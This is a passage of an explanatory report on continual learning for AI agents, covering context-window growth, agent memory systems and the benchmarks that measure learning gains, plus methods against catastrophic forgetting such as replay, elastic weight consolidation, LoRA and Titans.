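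Research models give Amodei's optimism some support. In *Every Token Counts*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a model with 8 billion weights that found the right information more than 90% of the time on most retrieval tests, in contexts of up to 16 million tokens. They had trained it on contexts of at most 32,000 tokens, so a suitable design can handle contexts much longer than those it was trained on. *MSA* (2026) reports running a model with a memory of 100 million tokens on two A800 processors. A person who produced 30,000 tokens each working day would take more than 13 years to fill that memory. But *DeepSeek-V4* shows retrieval getting visibly worse beyond 128,000 tokens in a model designed for a million. Finding a fact is also easier than learning a skill from the same text, so tests of memory need to measure both.

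The leading commercial models have settled at about a million tokens:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.
- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a million for that model and for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.
- Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives up to a million for the company's cheaper model.

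GPT-6 Astra could therefore hold about 31 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day, with no room for anything else. Growth has also slowed. OpenAI's windows grew 64-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, from 2,000 tokens to 128,000, but only about eightfold in the next three years. At the more recent rate, they would reach 3.75 million tokens, the amount needed for six months of work, in 2028 and 15 million in about 2030. Only the first date falls within Amodei's forecast for the video editor. However, the trend is a poor guide because it is short and depends on what companies choose to sell. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two million tokens in 2024, so Google could presumably sell a longer window than it does now if enough customers would pay for it.

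### What the defenders concede

None of these writers opposes continual learning. Lambert expects researchers to solve it eventually, but he thinks it will produce a new type of AI and that today's progress does not depend on it. He concedes that current language models have no hope of learning continually without memory features and access to a user's other work. He also concedes that his route may not lead to what some company leaders call superintelligence.

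In prosaic continual learning, notes give an agent the information it needs for a job, but the agent becomes more intelligent only when the developer releases a new model. This limit matters less as releases become more frequent. If a developer trained each day's lessons into a new version overnight, that would be continual learning even by a strict definition. DeepSeek presents its million-token context partly as a foundation for future work on "online learning", in which a model learns from data as it arrives.

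Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was working on having a single model learn on the job, and that longer contexts were one of several ways to do it. He was most confident about revenue, saying that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars. That could happen without AGI if models did a large share of the tasks in many jobs and people did the rest. He was more careful about the "country of geniuses". He thought broad training and in-context learning would provide a large fraction of it, but that "there may be gaps", and he did not say which kinds of work they might affect.

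## Can written notes and long contexts replace learning in the weights?

Any gaps of the kind Amodei allows for should appear in work where an agent has to build on what it did before. During 2026, several research groups tested frozen models on such work by giving them series of related tasks, letting them keep a record, and checking whether the record improved their results on later tasks.

### How an agent remembers

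An agent with external memory works in a cycle of five steps. For our bookkeeper's agent, the cycle would go like this:

1. The agent acts. It matches invoices to payments and reads 03/04 as 4 March, and the bookkeeper corrects it.
2. The harness records the session, including her correction.
3. A model condenses the record into a short note, "this supplier writes the day first".
4. The next morning, the harness retrieves what the new task needs. It puts the most important notes into the context window and searches the others for entries that resemble the task.
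5. The agent reuses the note and takes 03/04 to mean 3 April.

Any of these steps can go wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives four conditions for a useful memory: the store preserves it, a search finds it, the agent uses it, and the work improves as a result. As the store fills up, the note about one supplier may rank so low in searches that the agent never sees it, even though it is still stored. The paper's term for this is "functional forgetting". Irrelevant or outdated notes can also make the work worse.

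A harness can condense text during a session as the context window fills up, which programmers call compaction. It can also condense notes between sessions, when nobody is waiting for an answer, by having a model reread recent notes, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete what is out of date. This consolidation keeps the store small enough to search, but each rewrite may drop a detail that matters months later.

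OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, combines several of these methods. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap*, recommends giving it three layers of memory. The first is a file, AGENTS.md, which people write and review every quarter. The second is a set of memories that Codex generates and prunes automatically, with a 90-day retention period. The third is compaction. Codex's default instructions for compaction call for brief summaries, so Vaughan advises developers to replace them with instructions to preserve knowledge of the software's architecture. This might have helped Patel, who complained that Claude Code's summaries left out the reason for an improvement.

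The same memory can work well with one model and badly with another. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models in three agent harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Hermes, using either the harness's own memory or one of three add-on systems. It ran every combination on the test from *MetaClaw* (2026), which has 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays and gives the agent feedback on its earlier answers. The models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory. A test score therefore reflects the combination of model, harness and memory, and a poor score does not by itself show which part is at fault.

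### Measuring learning apart from ability

A strong model may do well on every task in a series without learning anything from the earlier ones. To measure learning, a tester has to run the same agent twice, once with its experience and once with its memory wiped before each task:

gain = score with experience kept − score with memory reset

Suppose two agents each process 100 invoices for a company with unusual rules. The stronger one gets 90 right when reset and 92 when it keeps notes, a gain of 2. The weaker one goes from 60 to 80, a gain of 20. The stronger agent learned less, but the company would still be better off using it.

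The stronger agent gained less partly because it had only ten mistakes left to correct. Researchers can allow for this by dividing each agent's gain by the number of mistakes it had left. That gives 2/10, or 20%, for the stronger agent and 20/40, or 50%, for the weaker one, so the weaker agent is still the better learner.

The main results of *Continual Learning Exam* compare agents that may submit each assignment once with agents that receive feedback after a failure and may try again. Allowing retries with feedback raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But a second attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything afterwards, so this comparison does not measure a gain in the sense above.

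The exam is also very strict. In one task, a chip company uses an old processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get them through a security review and write corrections for customers. Each of these five assignments has a checklist of 25 to 36 items, and missing one item means failing the assignment. The feedback names only the broad category of the mistake. An agent could learn a great deal from the first assignment and still fail the second over a detail. However, an agent can start at a later assignment with files the exam provides, so researchers could use the exam to compare experienced agents with fresh ones.

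### Six workplaces with hidden rules

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) ran each agent with and without its experience. Their benchmark has 301 tasks in six series, and each series has hidden regularities that a model cannot know from pretraining.

In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews, a column called vrf marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores more for a correct answer if it runs fewer. An agent that has learned the layout might need only one query, for a score of 14/15, or 0.93. Halfway through the series, the database is reorganised, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

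The agents used frozen models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, with several kinds of memory. The simplest was the full record of the series, kept in the context window. Another was a notepad that the agent rewrote at every step. Mem0 extracted short memories and retrieved the ten most relevant, while ACE updated a playbook after each task. Claude Code and Codex used their own compaction.

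Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record gained the most, 25.4% of its room for improvement, compared with 23.9% for the same model in Claude Code and 18.2% with the notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full record gained 20.1%, well ahead of the notepad at 7.8% and ACE at 8.6%, but Mem0 tied it at 20.2%. In the revised scores on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, in November 2026, Mem0 led the full record with GPT-5.4 by 22.4% to 18.9%, and Claude Code and the full record with Sonnet 4.6 were level at 24.1%. The margins of error in the original results were between 4 and 9 points for these four agents, so the tests are evidence against some memory designs but not against memory systems in general.

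The results for Sonnet 4.6 on individual series are better evidence of what notes can do, because both columns use the same model and only the memory differs.

| Series | What there was to learn | Gain with full record | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 database questions | What the tables and columns contain | +8.5 | +3.7 |
| 90 scans of radio signals | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | +16.8 | +16.2 |
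| 12 furniture sales forecasts | How demand grows by product and city | +4.8 | +5.8 |
| 19 software issues | How one codebase fits together | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 20 clinical studies | How patients' traits affect survival | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 120 poker hands | How each opponent plays | +23 | −202 |

In the first three series, a perfect answer, scan or forecast earns one point. The poker figures are in big blinds, the larger of the two compulsory bets.

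Experience helped most when the agents had to learn a stable fact about their surroundings, such as the frequency of a transmitter that had gone quiet. It barely helped in the clinical studies, where every system scored less than one point in total. Experts had judged that the underlying pattern could be learned, but correlations in the individual studies seem to have misled the agents.

In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds when it started every hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. The lesson was easy to write down, because the opponents follow fixed rules and one of them calls every bet. With the full record, the same model won 340, although the improvement over starting afresh is small enough to be chance. Neither the model nor the use of text can explain the loss, so the notes themselves are the likeliest cause. However, Gemini 3 Flash won 102 fewer big blinds with the full record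 than when it started every hand afresh, so experience can mislead an agent even without summarising.

In one of the individual failures that Asawa and colleagues also describe, an agent forecasting sales of a king-size bed frame in New York let one year's result outweigh everything it had seen about long-run demand. After one year's feedback, it decided its last forecast had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. After a slightly lower score, it decided the new forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580.

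Another agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients in the fifteenth clinical study. The study had not recorded the traits, such as family history, that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had recorded them, and the agent's notepad contained relevant material. But the agent dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates. The notepad met the first two of the four conditions for a useful memory but failed the third.

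### When the past is relevant

How much an agent gains also depends on how much its tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks into compositional streams, where later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and naive streams, where this isn't guaranteed. The table gives average accuracy on programming tasks, taken from *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results.

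| Memory design | Compositional stream | Naive stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

Shu and colleagues developed MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. It raised accuracy by 22 points when the tasks were built for reuse. In the naive stream, all seven memory designs scored below the agent without memory, though two did so by a point or less. But in another naive stream, set in a simulated science environment, MemProbe raised the success rate from 64.4% to 66.7%, while two other designs lowered it to about 59%, according to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*.

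Office work falls somewhere between the two streams. Our bookkeeper's invoices are much alike, so her agent should benefit from notes, but an assistant who gets an unrelated request every hour might do better without them. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, found that doing the subtasks in sequence generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

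In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on machine-learning research, which might itself produce better learners. Each agent worked through three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different sources, with 30 minutes for each problem. It could submit as many solutions as it liked and then had to choose one. In one condition the agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, and in the other it started afresh each time.

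Qin and colleagues measured both an agent's final result and how quickly it found good solutions. To measure speed, they averaged the agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes. An agent that goes from 0 to 75 points after 10 minutes and never improves gets 75 × 20/30 = 50, while one that takes 20 minutes to do the same gets 25.

| Agent's model | Final score when reset | Gain in final score | Gain in time-averaged score |
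|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Sonnet 4.6 did learn more than the stronger Opus 5, gaining 7.6 points, but Opus still finished ahead by 79.0 to 77.9. Sonnet's median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few large improvements account for most of its average gain. The two strongest models' losses are only slightly larger than the variation of up to 0.75 points that Qin and colleagues saw when they repeated the runs for one of those models.

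Every agent worked faster with experience, mostly because it reached a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 did so 9.2 minutes earlier than when it was reset. At a score of about 70, that head start alone adds 70 × 9.2/30, or about 21 points, which is nearly all of its gain in the last column. Averaged over the five agents, the lead from experience was 24 points after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points at the end. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent had any advantage left. The agents had kept useful code and routines, but there is no general sign that they had become better researchers.

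A further experiment casts some doubt on gain as a measure of learning. Agents wrote their findings on "insight cards", along with the evidence for each finding and when it held. Fresh agents then received cards from the same series, cards from an unrelated series or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved final results about as much as the relevant ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having any well-organised research advice, whether or not it draws on relevant experience. In one case, very specific cards also kept Sonnet using an inferior type of forecasting model. The experiment used only one short series, so the finding needs repeating.

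### An answer is not a method

In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at what kind of experience helps. One part of their benchmark has 50 computations in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The agent tries a computation and then receives either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code. It then has to do the same computation with new inputs.

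All seven models scored at least 32 percentage points higher on the new problems after seeing the method than after seeing only the answer. The Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% with the method and 6% with only the answer, while GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%. An agent that ran out of time was marked wrong, so the low scores include some slow attempts as well as mistaken ones.

Frozen models can therefore use a good written method immediately, though it helps that they can adapt supplied code. They are much worse at working out the method from a result. This is a serious weakness in a job, where experience often provides only results, such as a sales figure or an unhappy client. Changing the weights might not remove this weakness, because reinforcement learning also starts from results and usually needs a great many of them.

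In another part of the benchmark, agents ran a simulated vending business for a year and dealt with refunds, fraudulent emails and broken machines. GLM 5.1 made an average profit of $2,884 and Claude Opus 4.6 made $2,834, and both completed the year in all five runs. Hy3 Preview averaged $1,555 but completed only one run. Cheng and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones that had no memory at all, so the profits do not measure learning. Each decision drew only on the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent steps. Managing the business competently for a year evidently required very little memory in this simulation, because the stock, prices and cash balance already reflected earlier decisions.

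### Bad notes, weak models or the limits of text

When an agent that keeps notes learns little, it may have written bad notes, the model may have used good notes poorly, or text may be unable to convey the lesson. Only the last explanation supports the claim that notes cannot replace learning in the weights.

There is good evidence that bad notes and poor searches account for part of the problem. The poker result is one example, and *LongMemEval-V2* is another. It has 451 questions about an agent's past work on websites, with histories of up to 115 million tokens. The best conventional retrieval system answered 48.5% correctly. Accuracy rose to 72.5% when the researchers stored the sessions as files and let a coding agent search them, without changing the answering agent's weights or giving it more experience. The test measures whether an agent can recall past lessons, which it must do to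 apply them, but not whether its work improves.

The full-record agents in *Continual Learning Bench* are a better test of text itself, because nothing is lost in a summary as long as the record fits in the context window. The best of them captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, but no learner could achieve all of it. A perfect score in the database series requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about a database the agent has never seen. Nobody yet knows how a person would do, though Snorkel AI is working on a human comparison for some of the tasks.

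The clinical studies are the most likely to show a limit on what an agent can learn from text, since even the full record hardly helped. But an agent that trained its weights would have only the same 20 studies to learn from, with the same misleading correlations. Few training methods could find a subtle pattern in so little data, so the studies may be too hard for current agents, whether they learn from text or by training their weights.

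The choice of model also matters, and even in November the leaderboard listed only the original 12 combinations, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models may write better notes and draw better conclusions from them. There is some reason for caution, because as research agents Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish with better results when they kept their experience, although they also had less room to improve.

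These tests moderately support the persistence claim. When the work involved local facts to discover, agents that kept their experience often did far better than agents that started afresh. But a full-record agent treats the whole series as a single session, as in the reply Patel anticipated, where six months of work fit in the context window. The longest series had 120 short tasks, far less than six months of work.

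The evidence so far does not support the claim that agents must learn in their weights. Many of the failures the researchers describe involve lessons that would fit in a sentence, such as "this player never folds" or "demand for beds grows steadily". An agent that fails to write down or apply such a lesson needs better judgement about its notes. A laboratory could train that judgement before freezing the model, as the proposal for prosaic continual learning suggests.

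### The missing comparison

None of the five benchmarks has yet been used to compare notes with weight updates, because all the agents tested had frozen weights. Cheng and colleagues designed their benchmark to accept any method of learning, however, and Asawa and colleagues hope to add methods that change the weights.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests how notes and weights might compare. A person can inspect, correct or delete a note, and adding one does not damage the model's other abilities. An agent can use a lesson in its weights without searching for it, and the lesson may apply beyond the case that taught it, but it takes more work to add and is hard to find or remove later. Weights should therefore suit stable skills that an agent uses all the time, and notes single facts that may change. Our bookkeeper's date format belongs in a note, whatever the comparison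 shows for other kinds of work.

A third option appears in the furniture forecasts, where the agent keeps a folder of files from year to year and can save code and even trained statistical models in it. In one example from Asawa and colleagues, the agent fits a regression to several years of sales and stores separate growth rates for seating, tables and storage. These are learned numbers, like the weights of a neural network, but they are outside the language model and easy to inspect. Such tools could let a frozen agent learn much more than it can put into words, provided it can measure the result it is trying to predict.

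None of this tests the tacit skill in Patel's saxophone example. The closest of the five benchmarks is a third part of *AHABENCH*, in which an agent has up to 20 questions to uncover the explanation behind a strange story, since asking good questions is partly a tacit skill. Before the final story, the agent had worked through six others and could consult their solutions, model dialogues and its own scores. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37 points out of 100 on the final story, compared with 24 without the earlier ones. The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and +5.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance. That fits Patel's view that written experience conveys such skills badly, but six puzzles may not be enough to teach a person much either.

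*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests something closer to physical skill. An agent practises two basic tasks, then attempts a harder one that combines the skills from both. The agent either keeps the practice in its context or uses a separate skill-learning procedure. But the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can combine known actions in a new way, which is easier to describe in words than how to play a clean note on a saxophone.

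A fairer test would use a skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully explain, but that a computer can score, such as choosing video clips. A channel with several years of uploads already has the data. One copy of a model could read a written record of the old clips and their viewing figures, and a second copy could train on the same material. Both could then predict which of two new clips more people would watch to the end.

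## Can a large network keep learning without losing what it knows?

In such a test, the copy that trained on the clips might choose better clips but write worse code than before. Researchers first saw this kind of damage in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is still just as inevitable in large language models. There are now several ways to limit it, but researchers have tried most of them only on models far smaller than the ones people use at work.

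### How new training overwrites an old skill

A network with two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its answer is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it raises both weights equally from zero and stops at (1, 1), where the output is 2. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0, but the network outputs 1. Training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1 because x₂ is zero. With the weights now at (0, 1), the network gets B right, but its output for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

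The network was large enough for both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) solve both. Training on B did not reach those weights because raising w₂ does not reduce the error on B. A language model has billions of weights, but each can contribute to many skills, and training on a new subject adjusts whichever weights reduce the current errors. Developers have therefore generally avoided teaching a network one task after another. They mix the data so that every batch resembles the whole, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains.

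### Protecting the old task

The most direct remedy is replay, which stores old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Suppose training alternates between the two tasks and corrects each answer fully before switching. If the weights start at (0, 1), correcting A moves them to (0.5, 1.5), and correcting B then moves them to (0, 1.5). The next round ends at (0, 1.75). The error on A halves each round, and the weights approach (0, 2).

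Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to do without the old examples by recording which weights mattered for them. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B alone, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ estimates the importance of weight i from how much the network's output changes when that weight changes slightly. The penalty works like springs that pull the weights back towards their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

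In the example, both weights matter equally for task A, so F is 1 for each. If the loss is half the squared error and λ is 1, training settles at (0.5, 1). The network then answers 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, both wrong. A larger λ improves the answer to A and worsens the answer to B. No value of λ leads to (0, 2), because each spring holds one weight in place, whereas task A only requires the two weights to add up to 2.

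This usual version of EWC keeps only the diagonal of a larger table, the Fisher information matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the full form. For task A, the penalty becomes

(λ/2)(Δ₁ + Δ₂)²

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two weights. Lowering one weight by 1 and raising the other by 1 now costs nothing, so training finds (0, 2) whatever the value of λ. But a model with 8 billion weights would need a matrix with 64 billion billion entries, which nobody could store. The paper shows that for diffusion models, which generate images, a single direction in the space of weights captures the matrix well enough to be useful. In our example, one direction captures it exactly.

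Gradient projection is another way to reach (0, 2). It removes the part of each new update that would change the old answers. Here, the update "lower w₁" becomes "lower w₁ and raise w₂ by the same amount".

| Method | Final weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Replay | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Diagonal EWC, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
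| Diagonal EWC, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| EWC with the full matrix | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient projection | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Diagonal EWC can do better in real networks, because a large network has many solutions to a new task and some of them are probably close to its old weights. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object. After the last task, its average accuracy across all five was 69.5% with ordinary training and 84.9% with EWC, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single agent on ten Atari games and gave it one point for each game it could play at human level. Its total stayed below one point with ordinary training, but with EWC it learned to play several games. The agent also had other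 aids, including a few separate weights for each game and a module that recognised which game it was playing.

None of these methods fully prevents forgetting. Momeni and Liu (2025) point out in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* that penalties still let the old weights change and gradient projection often works poorly with complex networks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data grows with every task. But laboratories that train language models already have their old data, and replay has worked well at a fairly large scale. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues further trained a model with 10 billion weights on a newer collection of text, mixing in 5% of the old text and adjusting the size of the training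 steps. The resulting model matched one trained from scratch on both collections. In their summary of a 2025 seminar, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues call it unsustainable to retrain from scratch whenever new data arrives. The replay result suggests that laboratories don't always have to retrain from scratch.

Replay is less useful to a company that adapts a downloaded model, since it usually lacks the original training data, or to a developer whose customers won't let it keep their sessions. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) tries to shrink the stored data to a handful of examples that have the same effect on training as all the data so far. Its method beat the competing methods on average across five text datasets, but the only task was sorting passages into categories.

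Rice Business' *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes researchers' argument that an agent with limited capacity has to discard obsolete knowledge to make room. If our bookkeeper's supplier switches to writing the month first, a network that preserves the old rule will misread the dates on new invoices. Neither a stored example nor a stiff spring shows that a lesson has expired, so the network needs another way to determine when to discard it.

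### Networks that stop being able to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), and a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell apart two categories from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The network then learned another pair, and so on for 2,000 pairs, starting each time from the weights it already had. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model.

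The *Nature* version added a test with a larger network, which received five new categories of image at a time until it had 100. The network kept access to images from all earlier categories, so forgetting does not explain why it ended up about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100.

Three changes accompanied the decline. The weights grew large, some units stopped responding to any input, and the remaining units became less varied. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally replaces one of the least useful. The new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output before it has begun to learn. In a layer of 512 units, a replacement rate of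 one in 100,000 per training step means one new unit about every 195 steps. This rate fully maintained plasticity on the ImageNet pairs.

Later researchers have used the same test to look for a deeper cause. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) compares continual backpropagation with a training objective meant to keep the network near a critical state, the boundary between stable and chaotic behaviour. The paper also describes continual backpropagation as a method for reducing catastrophic forgetting. But the ImageNet test doesn't measure forgetting, because it scores the network only on the current pair and never retests it on the first pair after the 2,000th.

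This weakens Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The algorithm replaces only the least useful units, but it judges usefulness from recent activity. A unit that matters only for last year's work may look useless today, so continual backpropagation could erase knowledge the network should keep. Sutton may have another idea for protecting such units, but the published experiments address a different problem, the loss of a network's ability to learn new things.

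It is also unclear how soon a language model would lose plasticity. The fastest rate Jackson and colleagues give for Cursor's Composer is one update every five hours, and at that rate 2,000 updates would take about 14 months. However, successive updates to a programming agent have far more in common than unrelated pairs of photographs do, and a company can start again from a fresh base model before then.

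### Changing only a small part of the model

If damage comes from changing weights that other skills depend on, one answer is to change very few of them. Adapters go further and leave the original weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, a layer's table of weights W becomes

W + BA

where B and A are two thin tables and only they are trainable. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

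But a small correction can hold only a limited amount. Dan Biderman, who later co-founded Engram, and his colleagues tested this in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) by training language models with 7 billion weights on programming and mathematics. The adapters usually learned less than full retraining did but preserved more of the models' other abilities.

Engram trains a separate adapter for each team of customers, so one team's lessons cannot overwrite another's. This avoids a problem that Momeni and Liu describe with a formula. If a system keeps separate weights for each task t, its chance of giving the right answer y to an input x is

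P(y | x) = P(y | x, t) × P(t | x)

The first factor is the chance of a right answer with the right weights, and the second is the chance of choosing those weights. For Engram, the second factor is 1 because each request comes from a known team. Momeni and Liu consider forgetting solved in such cases. But each team's lessons all go into one adapter, so later lessons can overwrite earlier ones.

Sparse memory updates apply a similar idea inside the model. Some models have memory layers, which are large tables of entries of which each token uses only a few. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin, Engram's other co-founder, and her colleagues changed only the entries that a new fact uses much more than ordinary text does. They taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a set of new facts, then tested it on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89%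 with full retraining, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates, although it learned the new facts equally well with each method.

This is one of the clearest successes against forgetting. The LoRA result also shows that an adapter can do serious damage while it is switched on. But facts are the easiest case for the method, because a fact may need only a few entries. A skill such as editing video probably draws on much more of the network, so it is harder to find a small set of weights that only the new skill uses.

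### Lessons a model writes for itself

Protecting old knowledge doesn't help if the model learns little from the new material. A model that trains on documents, like one that trains on session transcripts, may learn only to repeat them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model with 7 billion weights list each passage's implications and then train an adapter on that list. Reinforcement learning rewarded lists that led to better answers. Without seeing the passage, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on its own list. But when it trained on many passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

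*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) goes further and removes the training. A model with 27 billion weights looks for the cause of its own mistakes and edits the weights responsible, using only its own reasoning in one conversation. In one version, it checks each edit on a set of practice problems and undoes the edit if the results are unsatisfactory. Over eight such sessions, the model became significantly better at 490 problems it had never seen, without notes or extra computation for each answer. The ability emerges with scale, which suggests that larger models may do it better.

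The result is remarkable, but it isn't yet continual learning, because every session starts from the base weights and each new edit replaces the previous one. The eight sessions are therefore separate attempts to improve the same model, and they don't show whether it could retain lessons added one on top of another.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights just before it answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight model ten worked examples of each task in a set of difficult reasoning tests. With the examples only in its context window, the model scored 50.5%. When they also trained an adapter on the same examples first, it scored 57.8%.

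This is close to the comparison missing from the tests of agents with notes, and it is good evidence that a model can learn more from the same experience when its weights change than when it only reads. The examples also stayed in the context window, so training supplemented reading. The benefit was temporary because each task had its own adapter, and nothing carried over to the next.

Titans, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in December 2024, builds this kind of updating into the model. Beside the main network is a smaller one, M, that serves as a memory. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a key k, which works like a cue, and a value v, which is what the cue should bring back. Leaving out a term that carries surprise over from earlier text, the update is

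M ← (1 − α)M − η∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last part measures the error in the memory's guess and changes its weights to reduce that error, by an amount that depends on η. Surprising text therefore changes the weights more than predictable text does. The factor α makes old changes fade. The memory stays the same size however much the model reads, whereas a KV cache grows with every token. After fine-tuning, Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly in a test that scatters the relevant facts through a million tokens of text. The largest version had only 760 million weights.

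Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Titans, and his colleagues generalised the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). In an ordinary language model, the attention layers adapt to every new token while the weights stay frozen. Their model, Hope, adds blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. The faster blocks pick up new material, and the slower ones hold more lasting knowledge.

In one experiment, models had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in their context. With ordinary in-context learning, a model lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang. A version with memory that updated at three speeds did almost as well as if it had learned each language alone. Hope also outperformed ordinary models of similar size on several standard tests, though the ordinary models were still better at recalling details from short texts.

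However, each user's copy soon has its own weights, so the system loses the efficiency of sharing one set among many users. The changed weights are also lost when the session ends unless someone saves them.

### How far the tests are from a job

Hope's largest version had 1.3 billion weights. In the publication Transformer, the roboticist Chris Paxton in effect called it still a toy compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which by one estimate has about a trillion. The researchers also added Hope's memory system to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights, but that model is still less than a hundredth of Gemini's estimated size.

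| Method | Largest model tested | What it had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | The contents of one long text |
| Sparse memory updates | 1.3 billion | A set of new facts |
| Hope | 1.3 billion, or 8 billion as an addition to Llama | New categories, and two languages in a row |
| *In-Cell Learning* (2026) | 1.4 billion | Four sets of facts in a row |
| Self-written lessons | 7 billion | Facts from short passages |
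| Test-time training | 8 billion | One puzzle at a time |
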